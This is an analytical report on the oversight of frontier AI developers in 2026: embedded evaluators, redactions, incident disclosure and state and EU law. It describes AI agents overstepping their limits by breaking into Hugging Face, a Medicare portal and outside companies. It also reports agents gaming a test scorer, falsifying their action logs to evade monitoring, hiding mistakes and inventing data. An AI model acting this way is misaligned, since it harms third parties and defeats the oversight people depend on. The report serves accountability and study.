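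In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's ten, but this could easily be a coincidence, because her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour mattered more, a much smaller boost would be enough.

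If the estimate is right and progress is twice as fast as before, METR's eleven weeks of work covered as much progress as about five months did at the old rate. An evaluator who takes as long as before to write a report will be describing an older generation of models when it comes out.

### The August risk report

METR's staff also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report while they were inside the company. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

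The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold, whereas the private report made it look like a close call.

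METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Saying "less than two" put the company on the safe side of that threshold with a false impression of precision, even if the wording was literally defensible.

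METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR reported. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" cross it, and on 10 November, five days after METR published, it said in an amended filing that it had. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's review may or may not have hastened the change, but without it the public would not have known that the company's private account was less certain than its published one.

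### What the redactions kept from readers

METR and Anthropic agreed that the company could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and that METR could say where material had been redacted and whether it mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

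Cotra writes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that it includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A sceptical reader would most want to see the argument on these two points. The remaining material is largely AECI, and a reader with only AECI could reasonably conclude anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling.

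METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another expert with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a guide to faster AI research would worsen the risk that METR was studying. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, because almost any good evidence about why its research has sped up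 would be useful to a competitor, and the same reasoning could justify hiding nearly all of it.

Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that it was too soon to talk about evaluators "verifying" what AI companies say about safety, because the companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Researchers don't yet know how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra proposed that evaluators instead investigate as scientists would and publish enough for others to form their own view. Companies would then learn from one another's methods, which they can't easily share in private. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster AI could join the discussion, and everyone could tell rigorous evaluators from those that were friendly to the companies.

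METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard, through no obvious fault of METR's. Readers can see that METR was candid about what was missing, but they can't tell whether it weighed the missing evidence well. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting "if this is what it takes to get the report". He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would let people outside the company see the evidence without publishing it. A gentler remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the same material and report separately. If the two disagreed, the public would learn something important without seeing any trade secrets.

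### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a much weaker commitment. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

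On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, with no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject to a short and limited redaction process, and to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms,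 but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff; SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
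| Scope and access | METR can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Each evaluator works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its own results and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | It can require redactions of certain sensitive information | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

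春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) compares METR's access with that of Anthropic's own team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and a place to work.

METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. As recently as 20 October it published a review of another part of the August risk report under an older agreement, which let the company veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They had seen only the company's internal version of the report. Under the newer terms Anthropic can't suppress the result, but it has more reason to redact because METR sees much more.

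Anthropic comes close to the forum's condition on access, at least for METR. OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators, but an agreed scope can be narrow, and Altman's promise of employee-like access will mean little outside that scope. A company with the right to request a delay to a report can't impose one, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse, and a report on a model's risks loses much of its value if it arrives after the launch.

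Independence is less straightforward. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research. Accenture is a large consulting firm that helps other businesses adopt AI, so it would have more difficulty meeting the forum's rule against other significant business with the company. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR holds no equity, but it needs access to frontier models to do its work. It lists five companies that have provided access and free use of their models, including Anthropic and OpenAI. This reliance is close to operational dependence, even if no single company could cut off all of METR's access.

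The forum's minimum for redactions is rather weak, because it lets a company protect "critical interests in intellectual property" as well as security and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason for removing most of METR's key evidence arguably fits that exception. A company could therefore meet the minimum and still give the public a verdict with little of the reasoning behind it. Charnock and colleagues are somewhat stricter, since they would have the evaluator say whether the redactions were material to its conclusions. METR did this, so readers know how much they are missing.

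Both arrangements are voluntary. Amodei described his commitment as unilateral, so nobody outside Anthropic can hold the company to it. OpenAI could narrow the scope of its agreements or let them lapse. But ending an arrangement after a critical report would look bad, which gives the evaluators some protection.

### Whether the evaluators can afford to be critical

METR acknowledged a problem with voluntary access in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the report's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

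That was probably true in the spring. It may be a little less true now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host evaluators and would be embarrassed to lose the best-known one. METR's conduct in November is also some evidence that it has not become deferential to the companies. When Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, METR said that the company's public wording had understated the speed-up, that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold, and that most of the best evidence was missing from the published assessment.

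The findings were not especially threatening, though. McCandlish largely agreed with them, and a report that a company's research is going twice as fast might please some investors. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic or OpenAI should withdraw a profitable model, or that its managers had misled the board. No embedded evaluator has yet published such a finding, so nobody knows how either company would react.

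Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says access isn't enough without expert evaluators and tests that someone else can repeat, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Repeatable tests would help with many of the problems with the current arrangements, because a second team could rerun them and METR would no longer have to ask for so much trust. They are feasible for monitors and sandboxes, where an attack either works or doesn't. For a question such as how much AI speeds up research, the evidence consists of one company's confidential records and its staff's opinions, so another team could repeat the work only if the company let it see them.

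## What incidents, resignations and dismissals revealed

The public learns some things about AI companies without an evaluator's help, when a victim notices a break-in, a company publishes its own mistake, or an employee leaves and explains why. In the main incidents of 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned of it | From whom |
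|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests (four cases) | Months before disclosure, in at least three cases | Anthropic, in at least three cases | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic |
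| OpenAI's list of agent misbehaviour (19 cases by 16 October) | Mostly May and June | Mainly OpenAI | In batches, including six cases on 16 September | OpenAI |

The public heard soonest about the Hugging Face attack, which the victim itself detected. Most of the other cases were discovered weeks or months later, when a developer searched its own records.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic began looking for incidents involving its own models only after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* put the total at four. The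 models had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported.

### The Hugging Face attack

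On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal data and login credentials. The company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its network. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI's name had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long.

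OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That gave OpenAI too much credit, because its alert came six days after the attack had ended, and agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* soon cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had noticed nothing until Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's August chronology largely supports their account.

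The same chronology, in OpenAI's technical report, shows that employees had seen warning signs well before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
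- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some fixes and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.

The activity that led to the break-in began on 8 July. Containment failed again, and by 13 July the agents had taken over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, though some colleagues had known about it for weeks. A duty to report serious incidents might not have helped outsiders here, because OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the incident was serious.

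### Six days at OpenAI's offices

METR had been calling for independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to one. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days on site over three visits.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions METR agreed to answer. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed, and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July.

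The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' raw written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the team back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set, which METR checked and found to cover the vast majority of the relevant activity.

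The team could not query the research model that had led the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. Nor could the team search OpenAI's systems directly, though it could ask for more data. Several subjects were outside the agreed scope:

- the agents' use of message boards in training since May
- their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training
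- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs had worked

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators concluded that about 1,200 had communicated on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Around 95% ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many had received impossible tasks by accident because ExploitGym's designers could not always tell whether a task had a solution.

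The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's July statement had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They attacked because they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, though OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful fakes. This is more worrying than stealing solutions, which a company can prevent by locking up the answer key, because falsified records would undermine the monitoring it relies on to catch misbehaviour. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The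 Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the case "a major warning shot".

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

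OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions METR had marked in the text. METR stood by its findings but admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about the agents but little about the company. The public knows about the warnings in May, June and early July only from OpenAI's account, which METR did not check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July.

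### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about it two months later. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. When it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the portal, which is run by another agency, Services Australia. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The breach happened early on 19 June in Canberra, so the AI Incident Database dates it 18 June.

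Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the 97 days between the breach and its announcement. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff did not open the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

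Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it and that the manner of the notification was also unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Albanese's complaint seems fair, since OpenAI could have found a better contact than a public inbox. But Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach, and an inquiry was to examine why. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

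Most of this detail became public because Fatima Payman, an Australian senator, asked for the correspondence. The government tabled almost 100 pages of it in November. In the emails, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so they, like OpenAI, were concerned with controlling the news.

### OpenAI's list

In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and publishing cases in which its models act without permission, evade oversight or coordinate without approval. The first six reports included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

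By 16 October the list had reached 19 cases. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them critical. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI took months to discover and disclose those two. The framework may shorten the time between discovery and publication, but it can't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

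### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon's view of the danger was therefore not unusual inside the company, but the two men evidently disagreed about whether someone who holds it should keep working there.

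David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson was unusually well placed to compare what OpenAI published with what its staff knew, so his opinion carries more weight than an ordinary employee's. But "broken" is hard to check. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more critical than the colleagues who stay, some of whom may have judged the same events differently. Departing employees help most when they make specific claims that others can investigate, such as the date of an ignored warning.

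### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups about their dismissal. OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had parted ways with them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both accounts.

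Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The letter warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

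OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that lets evaluators in still has secrets to protect, and a researcher who works with those evaluators every day could overstep without meaning harm. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it was evidently not trying to shut METR out. But METR's investigation depended on candid conversations with OpenAI's staff. Employees who see a colleague lose his job over his dealings with an evaluator, for reasons the company won't explain, will probably say less to evaluators in future. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

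### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, shortly before Robinson's departure became public, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

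This supports OpenAI's claim that it slows down when necessary. The company's own staff ran the tests, the model failed, and management accepted the result, although no regulator could have forced it to. The decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage against strong competitors, but perhaps not a severe one, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that month because of the Medicare breach, which would have made a failed release especially embarrassing. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company behaves under less scrutiny.

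A check before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led them.

### Why cases can't give rates

It is tempting to count the incidents and conclude that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' do. But the number of published incidents depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share published.

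Suppose one company has 100 incidents in a year, notices 10 and publishes 5. Another has 20, notices 16 and publishes them all. The second company publishes more than three times as many incidents as the first, although it had only a fifth as many. Outsiders know only how many incidents the real companies publish.

Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of agent runs, and an agreed way to count incidents. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents could count as one incident or 700. Dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by its billions of runs would give a tiny and meaningless number, because the 19 include only cases that reviewers recognised and the company chose to publish. OpenAI has also become better at spotting this kind of behaviour in old records. The concentration of cases in May and June may therefore reflect where it looked as much as when its agents behaved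 worst.

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield favour independent verifiers. They argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. They overstate this for Hugging Face, which detected the attack and published first, but they are right about Anthropic's break-ins and probably about the Medicare breach.

Voluntary disclosure makes the published cases unrepresentative in other ways. A company has more reason to disclose an incident if the victim is likely to find out anyway or a competitor has just admitted something similar, and less reason if the incident is embarrassing and no outsider has the evidence. The developers that look hardest and report most can also end up with the worst reputations. If a developer has published no incidents, its agents may have behaved well, or it may not have checked for incidents.

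## What laws and government interventions have done so far

Laws can make companies disclose incidents and risks they would rather keep private, and governments can sometimes block a release. But a strict law may go unused, and an official action may change little. By early December 2026, there was much more evidence about what the new laws required than about what they had achieved.

### California's SB 53

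Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers both the internal use and the release of its models. The law holds each company to its own promises rather than to a minimum level of safety, and the state's attorney general can enforce those promises with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review.

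When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

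Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind made its unexplained edits before the law took effect. Similar edits, if material, would now be illegal without an explanation, though a paragraph would be enough.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly:

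- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

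The state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last item could have applied. The agents had studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and they were being tested on hacking, not deception. But someone would also have had to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a company deciding whether to report itself is unlikely to conclude that on its own.

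Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047's definition of an incident would have been much easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because it included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

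California has set up the reporting system. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first summary, due in 2027, will combine the incidents and remove the companies' names. Because there are so few large developers, the state may struggle to include much detail without identifying the companies.

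California does not appear to have fined anyone under its AI safety law yet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. The group had made a related complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied then that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't required. These are allegations, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty, but the dispute shows that vague promises can be hard to enforce.

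It is difficult to show that SB 53 has made any model safer. The leading companies published frameworks and model cards before the law required them, so the documents published since January are weak evidence that it has had an effect. The law probably matters more for companies that would not otherwise publish them. If a large developer released a frontier model today with no safety documentation, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, it would risk a penalty.

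AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and adds that California needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development. Several people who worked on that report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not distant observers. If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, it should be judged by how much it gathers, and it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year.

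### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee who made one a monthly update on the company's response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a dangerous shortcut would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

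The law's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. Even if his account is right, SB 53 might not protect those communications. This is a serious gap now that the companies have invited evaluators in. The state could close it by protecting reports to approved evaluators.

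### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's approach. Neither was yet in force in early December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
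| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who work on serious risks | No section of its own; general state law applies | Staff who work on serious risks |

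New York's act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, but not AI.

The shorter reporting deadlines may have less effect than they appear to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, uses the same four-part definition of an incident as California's law. If the final law and Illinois's interpretation of it match California's, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have to be reported in Illinois at all, let alone within 72 hours.

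The main new requirement in Illinois's law is an audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says has "no analog in California or New York law". From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

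The engrossed text bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the old rules in Gujarat. The law does not require random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements. The state receives the redacted report too, so officials may be unable to check whether the auditor's most sensitive findings justified its conclusions.

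The audit also checks compliance with the framework, not its adequacy, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The engrossed text does require the report to cover how the company has empowered its senior staff, which may be the most useful part. A more demanding auditor might use the required assessment of internal controls to report, for example, that the executive responsible for safety had no power to delay a launch.

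Illinois would charge large developers the cost of administering the law, which should help pay for specialists. It would also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard included independent audits.

The federal government could still challenge the state laws. KPMG lists a federal executive order against state AI rules as a risk, but also suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard. As of July, Wilson Sonsini reported no federal challenge to the California or New York law, but thought the Illinois law might be more open to one because of its audit requirement. Companies may prefer to prepare one set of documents for all three states, which would give the strictest state some influence outside its borders before its law takes effect.

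### The EU's rules and the first inquiry

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, could pose a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

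A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code asks a developer to send the AI Office a safety report before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, and normally to include independent external evaluation. It also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, so it is much more likely than SB 53 to cover a hacking incident in which nobody is hurt. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

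For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.01% of that company's revenue.

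The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon tested the new powers. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission had asked both companies for information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

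The Commission has used its powers to question companies and has received answers, but it has not announced any finding, fine or restriction. A formal investigation would still be significant, because the Commission could obtain records that the companies had not volunteered. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. The Commission could ask about both, though it might keep much of what it learned confidential.

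The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Because the incidents happened during tests, legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered them, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources made the opposite argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

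The exemption looks strongest for the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. It looks weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already public and its developer's duties still applied when its own staff used it. The Act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, which fits poorly with agents that got out by accident.

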